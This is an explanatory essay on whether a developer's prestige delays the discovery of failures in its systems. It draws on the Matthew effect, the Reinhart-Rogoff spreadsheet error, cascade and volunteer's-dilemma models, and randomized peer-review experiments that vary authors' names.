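# How a developer's prestige delays discovery of its systems' failures

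## What prestige, failure and delay mean here

People who build a forecasting tool, a medical risk score or an AI model usually publish figures on how well it works. Nobody has time to test everything, so most users take those figures on trust, based partly on the developer's reputation. A good reputation may make faults harder to find, because people who trust a developer see less reason to check. Or it may make them easier to find, because more people read and use a famous developer's work, and finding a fault in it earns more credit than finding one in an obscure developer's work.

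The study of prestige in science goes back largely to Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University. *The Matthew Effect in Science*, published in 1968, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists got too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, published in 1988, he acknowledged that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that the 1968 paper should have carried both their names.

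Merton's 1968 argument concerns reading as well as credit. Scientists cannot keep up with their journals, so they use cues such as the author's name to decide what to read. In a study of psychologists that Merton cites, the name accounted for 15 to 23 percent of these choices. Merton suggested that readers also go through a famous author's paper more carefully because they expect more from it, which ought to help expose faults. But he also described prestige becoming an "idol of authority". A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript that had lost its author's name, taking it for the work of a crank, then found merit in it on learning that the author was the physicist Lord Rayleigh. Merton wrote that "next to nothing is known" about how often editors and referees behave like this. The paper thus offers only a conjecture that prestige helps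 expose faults and an anecdote suggesting that it can keep them hidden.

### The terms

Prestige here means the standing that leads others to trust a developer, author or institution before they examine a particular piece of its work. A hospital that shortlists software because of who sells it is responding to prestige. Deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without testing it. If the anecdote is accurate, the committee deferred to Rayleigh. Prestige doesn't have to produce deference, since a reader can admire an author and still check the calculations.

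Scrutiny is work that others do to test a claim or system. Famous work can get a great deal of attention, meaning that people notice it, but very little scrutiny. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which reported that economic growth falls off sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds 90 percent of annual output. The paper received wide attention. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, counted more than 500 Google Scholar results for it and 76 media features listed on its authors' website. It was also the only evidence on the effects of high debt in the budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013. Herndon and colleagues scrutinized the paper by recalculating its averages. They found that advanced economies with debt above the threshold had grown by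 2.2 percent a year between 1946 and 2009, rather than shrinking by 0.1 percent as the original paper reported.

A failure is a system performing materially worse than its developer said, or a published result that does not hold up, whether or not anyone was dishonest. The figure of minus 0.1 percent is a failure, and so is a risk score that sorts patients well in its developer's hospital but barely better than chance in another.

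Discovery delay is the time from when a failure could first have been found to when it is publicly established. The debt paper shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce its results from the data Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online, which did not specify the exact series, years and methods used. They asked for the working spreadsheet, received it on 4 April 2013 and posted their critique on 15 April. The delay is about three years if counted from the debt paper's publication, but eleven days if counted from when they received the spreadsheet. Counting from publication seems better, because the wait for the spreadsheet is part of what needs explaining.

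Correction delay is the time from a public, well-founded criticism to a retraction, correction or withdrawal. It can end for one part of a criticism and continue for the rest. Reinhart and Rogoff conceded a spreadsheet error but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. Six months later, Rogoff (2013) still accused the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*.

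### Five stages between a failure and its correction

First, someone has to decide to check. They then judge what they can see, which may be only a paper or a table of results. Next, they rerun the system or the analysis, and they or others test the system where people use it. Finally, they have to get the criticism accepted by whoever can correct the record. Real cases don't always follow this order. For example, a nurse may notice a run of false alarms before anyone has rerun anything.

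A developer's prestige might lead people to check its systems sooner, but then make editors slower to believe what those people find. A single figure for the whole delay would hide both effects.

It can also be hard to say what has influenced a checker. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation, and got 1.02, where the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Barnett heard of the other result, repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Barnett did run the test again, so this is not deference in the strict sense. Einstein's name may have influenced him, but so may the theory of the day, which predicted a value of 1 and seems to have misled Einstein and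 de Haas as well. Jeng thinks such cases clearly show bias, but that it is unclear at what point the bias entered.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of rerunning. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, while replicability means getting them from new data gathered to answer the same question. "Replication" here covers both, so it includes Herndon and colleagues' work with the original spreadsheet.

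Testing a system where people use it usually means external validation, which means running the model on data from a place or period that its developer did not use to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the tester must apply the model exactly as its developer specified it, without refitting it to the new patients. The usual measure of success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model scores five patients for their risk of kidney injury. The two who later develop it scored 0.8 and 0.3, and the three who stay well scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching each sick patient with each well one makes six pairs. The model scored the sick patient higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would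 give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Riley and colleagues give a real example of a model built on 2,188 patients to predict death after a heart attack. Among 38,642 other patients from the same clinical trial, it ranked 80.8 percent of such pairs correctly. But where it predicted a chance of death above about 30 percent, the true figure was 5 to 30 percentage points lower. This kind of error doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Whether such a model has failed depends on whether its developer promised a good ranking or accurate risks.

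Any developer's model normally performs somewhat worse on new data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that a model often looks excellent on the data that shaped it and much worse on other data, even from the same population. The review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that, in studies that compared the two directly, AUCs often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients. A drop of that size is unremarkable in a famous developer's model, but it is still a failure if the developer advertised the higher figure for hospitals in general.

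In general-purpose AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. When they release a model, they publish a system card, a document with its benchmark scores and the results of their other tests. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's system or claims.

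In academic publishing, the last stage, acceptance, can take the form of a retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on an article. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, wants editors to publish the notice "as soon as possible" once they are convinced that an article is seriously flawed. But Retraction Watch reports in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that some journals take years to open an investigation, or to act on one that a university has already finished.

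An outside observer sees hardly any of this, only the release date, the correction date and the silence between them. The silence is the same whether nobody checked, somebody checked and was satisfied, somebody tried to rerun the work and could not, or a journal delayed acting on a complaint. *How not to Excel* (2013) notes that other researchers had already tried and failed to replicate the debt paper's results during the three quiet years after its release. Those years look like deference to two eminent economists, but the researchers who tried to check lacked the spreadsheet, and more scepticism would not have given it to them.

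### What else comes with prestige

Well-known developers differ from unknown ones in more than their names, and several of the differences can slow discovery without anybody deferring to anyone.

Secrecy is the plainest cause of delay other than prestige. Google did not publish the full list of search terms behind Google Flu Trends, its service for estimating flu cases from web searches, so neither sceptics nor admirers could rerun the system. Riley and colleagues observe that outsiders can use some machine-learning models only through software or a server that the developer controls. Commercial contracts have a similar effect when they limit what customers may publish. They also make it harder to tell whether customers adopted a system because they trusted it. Hospitals got the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score for a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the company that already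 supplied their records software, so they may have switched it on without any special faith in the score.

Wide use cuts both ways. It puts more people in a position to notice a fault, and it raises the cost of admitting one.

Technical difficulty can also cause delay, and it complicates even the best-known story of deference in physics. In 1913 Robert Millikan used charged oil drops to measure the charge of the electron and got 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, about 0.6 percent too low. Richard Feynman later said that the physicists who followed hunted for mistakes when their values were well above Millikan's and looked less hard when they were close, so the accepted figure rose only gradually. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), which collects the published values, gives this story rather weak support. The list has no new measurement between 1917 and 1928. An X-ray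 method then gave 1.5924 in 1928, 1.5988 in 1929 (with a margin of error wide enough to include the modern value) and 1.6031 in 1931, which is close to right. Oil-drop results depended on the viscosity of air, for which Millikan had used a wrong figure, and physicists needed a different method to avoid that problem.

*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) adds another possible explanation. Millikan left some drops out of the published data and so reported too small a margin of error, which may have kept later researchers close to his value. Such a narrow margin would have made a higher reading look suspicious even if Millikan had had no prestige. Deference, the lack of a second method and an overconfident margin of error would therefore all produce the same slow rise in published values.

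Finally, a developer may deserve its prestige. If it makes fewer mistakes than others, we would expect fewer corrections on record.

### The comparison a causal claim needs

Prestige delayed a discovery if the same fault would have been found sooner in an unknown developer's system. The comparison has to change the developer's name while keeping the fault, the difficulty of finding it, access to the system and the number of users the same. Merton set a similar condition for the Matthew effect in 1988, requiring that the contributions compared be "identical or at least much the same".

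*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) shows how much the estimated effect of prestige depends on controlling for the quality of the work. The study covered articles that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them, so the award could not have changed the articles' quality. Each article was paired with a very similar one by a contender who had missed out, and citations were compared before and after the announcement. When the study controlled only for the quality of the scientist, the award seemed to have a fairly large effect. When the articles were matched as well, the effect was small and brief. It was larger where readers had less other evidence of quality, for instance with papers in lesser journals or in new areas of science. Citations measure recognition, though, and don't show whether anybody tested the paper. A study of deference would need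 the same design with the time to discovery of an error as its outcome.

Counting known errors is no substitute for measuring delay. If famous institutions have more known errors, that may be because more people look or because there is more to find. *Deep Impact* (2013), a paper on journal rank, attributes the unreliability of much research to pressures on authors rather than to closer reading. A lack of checking doesn't prove deference either. Collins and colleagues count more than 600 published models for predicting the course of covid-19, and about two-thirds of the studies in the kidney-injury review had no external validation. Most of those developers are not famous. Prediction models commonly go untested, so if a prestigious one goes untested for three years, its prestige has caused a delay only if an obscure one would have been tested sooner.

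Faults in systems that few people use are also hard to count, because some may never be discovered. Those faults have no discovery date, so the average delay excludes them and makes unknown developers' faults seem to be found sooner than they are.

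## Deciding whether to check

Checking someone else's system takes time, and most checks find nothing. A person deciding whether to make one has four quantities to weigh. Let s be the chance, in that person's opinion, that the system has a fault, and d the chance that a check would find the fault if it exists. Let B be the reward for finding it and c the cost of checking. The check is worth making if

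s · d · B > c.

The reward could be money, a publication or the safety of one's own patients, as long as B and c are in the same units.

Prestige lowers s, because people expect fewer mistakes from a well-regarded developer. It may raise B, because finding a fault in famous work makes a better publication. It may also raise c, because a famous developer can have more lawyers, more friends among senior colleagues and a more complicated system. The table gives made-up figures for one system under different names, with d fixed at 0.5.

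| Developer | s | B | c | s · d · B | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.30 | 100 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Famous, same reward | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | No |
| Famous, larger reward | 0.05 | 500 | 10 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Famous, larger reward and cost | 0.05 | 500 | 20 | 12.5 | No |

People suspect the famous developer a sixth as much, so the reward has to be six times as large to give them the same incentive to check. A fivefold increase is enough here only because the expected reward for checking the unknown developer's system was higher than it needed to be. Experiments that show reviewers the same work with and without a famous name test whether prestige lowers suspicion (s). The finding that attention predicts retraction suggests that fame can also prompt checks.

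A check can fail the test for reasons unrelated to prestige. For Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper, d was low for anyone without the working spreadsheet. B can be low because nobody rewards repetition, whoever did the original work. *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974) describes a psychology student at Cornell who wanted to repeat another researcher's rat experiment before changing its conditions. Her professor told her that this would waste time, since someone had already done the experiment. It also describes a physicist at the National Accelerator Laboratory who compared his results on heavy hydrogen with someone else's on light hydrogen, from different apparatus. He couldn't get machine time to measure light hydrogen himself because doing so wouldn't have produced a new result.

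The rule also leaves out any reward for a check that finds no fault. Suppose such a check earns 8, perhaps as a fee. The expected reward for checking the famous developer in the second row then rises from 2.5 to about 10.3, which just covers the cost of 10. The checker receives most of that reward whether or not there is a fault, so their opinion of the developer matters much less.

### Anomalies

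Suppose a user sees an anomaly that is five times as likely when the system has a fault as when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the user should multiply the odds of a fault by five. For the unknown developer's system, a 30 percent chance of a fault (odds of 3 to 7) rises to about 68 percent (15 to 7). For the famous developer's system, a 5 percent chance (1 to 19) rises to only about 21 percent (5 to 19). A second, independent and equally strong anomaly raises that to about 57 percent (25 to 19).

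Suppose a check costs 20 and the reward is 100 for either developer, so checking is worthwhile once s passes 40 percent. The unknown developer's system then gets checked after one anomaly and the famous developer's after two. If users share what they see, deference delays the check only until the second anomaly appears.

If users don't share the anomalies they see, nobody may ever check the system. Five users who each see one anomaly will each put the chance of a fault at 21 percent and carry on as before. Their combined evidence would put it above 99 percent. This assumes the five anomalies are independent. If all five users made the same mistake in setting up the system, their anomalies count as only one piece of evidence.

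The factor of five also depends on how much users trust themselves. Users who think they often make mistakes will treat an odd result as weak evidence of a system failure, because the error may be their own. If Feynman's story about Millikan is right, physicists privately dismissed their high readings as their own errors, so readers of their papers could not have combined the discarded values. Millikan's margin of error was too small, which would have encouraged them to do this. The modern value lies more than fourteen of his standard errors above his result. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* applies a more cautious method to the same data and gets a 68 percent range that includes the modern value.

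### Informational cascades

People often know what others have decided but not what those others found out. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens when everyone responds sensibly to this. In its simplest model, people in a queue decide one at a time whether to adopt something that is as likely to be worth having as not. Each person sees the decisions of everyone ahead and gets a private signal that is right with probability p, which is more than one half.

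Suppose the first person's signal is favourable, so she adopts. The second person adopts too if his signal is favourable, and tosses a coin if it is unfavourable, because the two signals then cancel out. If both adopt, the third person should adopt whatever her own signal is, because the first signal was certainly favourable and the second probably was. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was in. He adopts as well, and so does everyone after him, which is called an informational cascade. If each signal is right 75 percent of the time, the formula in the paper gives about a 19 percent chance that a long queue settles on the wrong choice. If people could also see each other's signals, a long queue would almost certainly settle on the right one.

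Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and before anyone arrives A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels the first's, so she goes by the slight initial advantage and picks A. Everyone else does the same. By not using her own information, the second person harms the people behind her, and Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

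Prestige speeds this up. If everyone knows that the first person has the most accurate signal, the second person should ignore his own, and everyone after him follows the first person's opinion too. In a version where everyone else's signals are equally accurate, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that people from the third onwards do better if the first person is slightly less accurate than the rest rather than slightly more, because the second person then acts on his own signal and the others can learn from it. The same paper applies the idea to science. Few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, so the authors expect a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

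In these models the private signals are free, whereas checking a system takes time and money. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), also describes a version in which people have to buy their signals. If the price is low enough for the first person to buy a signal, nobody else buys one, however low the price is. A single signal of the same quality could never give the second person a reason to depart from the first person's choice, so it isn't worth buying. If hospitals behaved like this, only the first of a hundred hospitals to adopt a piece of software would test it.

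Refusals are also harder to see than purchases. In the survey's example, anyone can find out how many cars Tesla has sold, but not how many people considered buying one and decided against it. In one model it describes, people see only the number of adopters and don't know their own place in the queue. In that model, everyone in a large population eventually adopts, whether or not the product is good. Refusals by hospitals that try a well-known company's product and quietly decline it would be just as hard to see.

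Real people herd less than these models predict. *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) tested the version in which players pay for signals and found that they bought too many. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments on learning from others. The average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, whereas a fully rational player would have done so at any odds better than even. This should make cascades weaker in experiments than in theory. But these players were weighing their signals against other players' choices, and a user whose result conflicts with a famous laboratory's may well trust her own result less than they trusted their signals.

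Cascades should also be easy to break, since they rest on so little information. In the 1992 model, one public signal slightly weaker than any single person's private signal can be enough, even after millions of people have followed the herd. With signals that are right 75 percent of the time, a queue of 1,000 people has an 81 percent chance of ending on the right course. The chance rises to 86 percent if, on average, one extra signal becomes public along the way, and to 98 percent with ten. A few published tests could therefore help a lot, provided that people know how little information the consensus rests on, but often they don't. The survey discusses "correlation neglect", in which people treat the choices of a hundred imitators as a hundred separate judgements. In models with this mistake, people can grow steadily more confident of something false, and a small amount of contrary evidence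 no longer changes their minds.

Published measurements in physics sometimes look like a cascade that breaks. Jeng describes graphs from the Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particle properties. In these graphs, results cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. Independent measurements should scatter around the true value. Jeng thinks the bias is clear but the mechanism isn't. Physicists who share a faulty method could produce the same pattern without imitating anyone.

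### When many people could check

A famous developer usually has more users, any of whom could test its system. Whether this helps depends on who gains from a check. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann studied the case in which everyone gains if someone acts, but only the person who acts bears the burden. He connected it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders in emergencies.

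Suppose N onlookers each receive B if at least one of them checks, and each one who checks loses c, which is less than B. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other. Each would want to check if nobody else were going to, but not if everyone else were. The only equilibrium in which all the onlookers behave alike is therefore for each to check with a probability p that leaves the others indifferent between checking and not checking.

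An onlooker who checks gets B − c for certain. One who doesn't gets B unless all the other N − 1 onlookers also hold back, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

B − c = B · [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)], and so (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/B.

Each onlooker therefore holds back with probability (c/B)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that all N do so is

(c/B)^(N/(N−1)).

If the effort of checking equals a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody checks is 4 percent with two onlookers, about 9 percent with three and about 17 percent with ten, and it approaches 20 percent as the crowd grows. Each onlooker checks 80 percent of the time in a group of two but only about 16 percent of the time in a group of ten, and the extra people don't fully make up for the drop.

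This calculation assumes that there is a fault and that any check will find it. Without those assumptions, the expected benefit of checking is s · d · B, and the relevant ratio is c / (s · d · B), assuming a second check would find nothing the first had missed. For the unknown developer in the table, this ratio is 10/15, and the chance that nobody checks rises from 44 percent with two onlookers to 64 percent with ten. For the famous developer with the same reward, the cost exceeds the expected benefit, so nobody checks however many onlookers there are.

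The result is very different if the first person to find the fault gets the whole reward. Suppose that c is still a fifth of B and that everyone who checks is equally likely to be first. With two onlookers, both will check, since an even chance of B is worth more than c. With ten, each checks about half the time, and the chance that nobody checks is roughly 0.1 percent, compared with 17 percent when everyone gets the benefit. Academic credit works somewhat like this, while a hospital that wants its own alarms to be reliable is closer to Diekmann's case. A large audience therefore protects much better against mistakes in a famous paper, where critics can make a name for themselves, than against mistakes in a product whose users just want it to work.

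Some people also want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to all but one member of each group, then let the others volunteer to give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get a payment too. The group needed only one volunteer. When the sum was $1 and donors stayed anonymous, 22 percent of participants volunteered at the first opportunity, which the researchers take as a sign that they wanted to be the one to help. When donors' names were announced afterwards, 36 percent did. When the sum was $4, the figures were 15 percent with anonymity and 19 percent with names announced, so recognition seems to have made less difference when helping cost more. Even if only 15 percent of onlookers want to be the one who helps, a group of a hundred onlookers will almost certainly include such a person. But rerunning a complicated analysis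 can take weeks and requires skills that few onlookers have.

Laboratory groups have had a volunteer more often than Diekmann's formula predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play the game once, in groups of between 3 and about 100, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5 or 8 euros. In the groups of about 100, around a fifth of people volunteered, while the formula predicts less than 1 percent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among groups of three, 67 percent had one at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher. The evidence on large groups is limited because there was only one group of each of the two largest sizes at each cost. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, got a similar result over repeated rounds with groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups,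 as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have a volunteer.

These games don't measure delay, because everyone has to choose at once. Kopányi-Peuker describes another experiment, in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. Someone invested in about 84 percent of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those they did so at the last moment. Someone who suspects a fault in a published system usually has no deadline, and can go on hoping that someone else will look into it.

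### The case for deferring

Deference can be sensible, because a low s may be correct for a developer that has made few mistakes. Suppose that 5 percent of a famous developer's claims are faulty, compared with 30 percent of unknown developers' claims, and that a check still finds half of all faults. Someone with time for ten checks will find 1.5 faults on average by checking only the unknown developers, and 0.25 by checking only the famous one. Dividing the checks equally would find fewer faults than checking only the unknown developers, even if it seemed fairer. Weizsäcker's 13 experiments also show that trusting others too little can be expensive. When players would have earned more by following others against their own signals, they usually did not, and they lost a substantial part of their possible earnings.

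But counting faults ignores how much harm each one can do, and a fault in a system that hundreds of hospitals use can hurt far more patients than one in a system that nobody has bought. The person who checks does all the work and gets only a small part of the benefit. Each user may therefore be right to defer, even though users as a group would be better off if some of them didn't. Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion about herding, that people who don't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing what anyone else has chosen. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that a doctor giving a second opinion shouldn't be told the first.

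A good record in one kind of work is also much weaker evidence about another. A company that has supplied reliable record-keeping software for decades has shown that it can store and retrieve patients' data. Predicting which patients will become seriously ill takes different methods, and the company may be no better at it than a newcomer. If a hospital assumes a 5 percent chance of a fault because of that record, when 30 percent would be right, it will skip a check worth making.

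A developer's record may also be clean only because nobody examined its products. Suppose that developers are either careful, with faults in 5 percent of their products, or careless, with faults in 30 percent, and that a user initially thinks the two equally likely. The developer has released ten products with no known faults. If outsiders would have found half of any faults, this record raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50 to about 80 percent. If they would have found only one fault in twenty, it raises the chance to just 53 percent, and if nobody was checking, the record is no evidence. A user who mistakes an unexamined record for a well-tested one will put the chance of a fault in the next product at about 10 percent, when it should be 17 or 18. Deference makes this mistake easier to make, because a developer's clean record tends to grow longer when fewer people check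 its products.

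## Judging the same work with and without a famous name

People who do examine a piece of work may still go easier on it because of who made it. Researchers measure this by giving reviewers identical work under different names. Most of their experiments concern peer review, in which a journal or conference asks experts to assess a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Reviewers know who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

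### A Nobel laureate and a junior colleague

In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues found that an author's fame had a very large effect on peer review. They used a real finance paper by two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who both worked at Chapman University. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42. They hadn't posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look it up. A finance journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports.

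Each reviewer saw one author's name or neither. A name might affect who agrees to review as well as what they conclude, so the researchers also varied whether it appeared in the invitation, for a total of five conditions.

| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Reports | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
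| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |

The three middle rows give the cleanest comparison, because all those reviewers agreed to read the paper without knowing who wrote it. Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's name halved the share who recommended rejection, and showing Inoua's raised it by 17 percentage points. Among them, about one in five who saw Smith's name wanted to accept the paper without changes, compared with one in fifty who saw Inoua's name or none. Smith's name also raised the paper's scores on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions.

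Fame attracted more reviewers. Of the people who answered the invitation, 38.5 percent agreed to review when it named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. But the extra reviewers who came because of Smith's name were no harsher than the others who saw it. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who first saw it on the manuscript. An unknown author at an ordinary single-blind journal may therefore lose less than the middle rows suggest. The gap between 52 and 48 percent isn't statistically significant.

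The reviewers judged one paper in one field and knew they were taking part in a study of peer review. The researchers point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned, so prejudice about skin colour could explain part of the difference.

A bigger problem for studying discovery delay is that nobody knows what the right verdict was. Reviewers who saw Smith's name may have overlooked faults that others noticed, or they may have noticed the same faults and trusted him to fix them. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment needs a paper with known faults.

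### Planted errors

Kanu Okike, of the Kaiser Moanalua Medical Center in Hawaii, and his colleagues ran such an experiment at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, a journal that already offered both kinds of review. They wrote a manuscript about an invented study of communication and safety in the operating room, put five subtle errors in it, and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 62 reviewers saw these names and 57 did not.

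Seeing the authors' names made reviewers more favourable. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87 percent of reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, against 68 percent of those who didn't. Okike told Retraction Watch that reviewers who saw the names also gave scores about one point higher on a ten-point scale, and that the difference was significant in seven of eight categories.

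But the two groups found the same number of errors. The researchers had hypothesized that famous names would make reviewers less likely to spot the planted errors, according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*. Taken at face value, the result means that famous names made reviewers more willing to recommend publication but no more likely to miss errors. If that holds elsewhere, hiding a famous developer's name would make reviewers stricter without helping them find more errors.

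The evidence that the two groups detected errors equally well is weak, though, because reviewers in both caught fewer than one of the five errors on average, which left little room for prestige to lower the number. If reviewers who didn't see the names found 0.75 errors each, and seeing the names reduced this by a third, to 0.5, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 45 percent of the time. This assumes that each reviewer had the same independent chance of catching each error. If the errors had been easier, so that reviewers without the names caught half of them, the same trial would almost always have detected a fall of a third. Okike's result makes a very large effect on detection unlikely, but it is compatible with a substantial one.

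An earlier trial shows that this method can detect differences in how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes how Emerson and colleagues sent two versions of a manuscript to 210 reviewers at the same orthopaedics journal and one other. One version reported that a treatment worked, and the other that it made no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version. Their expectations or hopes apparently affected how hard they looked, so an author's name plausibly could too.

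Counts of errors can also understate what reviewers notice. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. One reviewer later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that they had thought the paper beyond saving, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted. A reviewer who intends to reject a paper has little reason to list every mistake. In Okike's trial, the stricter group could therefore have left out some errors it noticed, making the two groups look more alike than they were.

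### Real submissions

Experiments with a single manuscript can't show how often prestige matters in ordinary reviewing. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 real submissions to a computer science conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and gave each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. They used the blind reviewers' scores to account for differences in quality between papers.

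Seeing who wrote a paper multiplied the odds of a favourable review by an estimated 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper with a 20 percent chance of a favourable review when its authors were hidden would have about a 34 percent chance if reviewers saw that it came from one of these companies. Reviews were about 2,070 characters long whether or not reviewers saw the names, so their length is no evidence that reviewers put in less effort when they knew the authors.

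Names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers bid for the ones that interested them. Those who could see the names bid for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who couldn't. They also slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies when bidding, and later rated those papers more kindly.

These estimates face a serious statistical objection. According to *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), the test that Tomkins and colleagues used can, in unfavourable conditions, report a nonexistent bias at least half the time, even when it is set to do so less than 5 percent of the time. This can happen when the blind reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality and quality is correlated with the authors' affiliations. If papers from the top companies really are better on average, a noisy score captures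 only part of their advantage, and the rest may appear in the analysis as an effect of the company's name. The scores at this conference were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.38 between two blind reviewers of the same paper. The effect may still be real, but its size is doubtful. Huber's and Okike's experiments don't have this problem, because their reviewers all read the same paper.

Tomkins and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Peters and Ceci, who took twelve published papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under made-up names and obscure, made-up institutions. The journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine, often because reviewers now saw serious flaws in the methods. Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence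 that a famous name can stop reviewers from seeing faults. Reviewers disagree so much that some of those papers would have been rejected too. When another computer science conference had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38 to 64 percent of the first one's choices.

Most randomized trials of hiding authors' names have found no effect. PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* lists ten of them, including Huber's and Okike's. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools some of the medical trials, estimates that hiding names multiplies the odds that a reviewer recommends rejection by 0.77. The margin of error runs from 0.39 to 1.50, so hiding names could make reviewers considerably more lenient or harsher.

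These averages can hide a prestige effect, because a famous author's gain offsets an unknown author's loss. In Huber's experiment, the rejection rate was 23 percent under Smith's name and 65 percent under Inoua's. The average of the two is 44 percent, close to the 48 percent for the anonymous paper, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that names hardly mattered. The average scores with and without names were also almost the same at the computer science conference.

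In an experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank found that hiding authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions. Those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were.

### Hiding names as a remedy

Journals that want to reduce the influence of names can require anonymity or make it optional. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, studied the optional approach at IOP Publishing, a large publisher of physics journals. Starting in November 2020, the publisher encouraged authors to remove their names from manuscripts but didn't check whether they had. The study covers 156,015 submissions to 57 journals, 49 of which adopted the policy at different times over about a year. This let the researchers compare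 the change at a journal that had just adopted the policy with the change over the same months at journals that hadn't.

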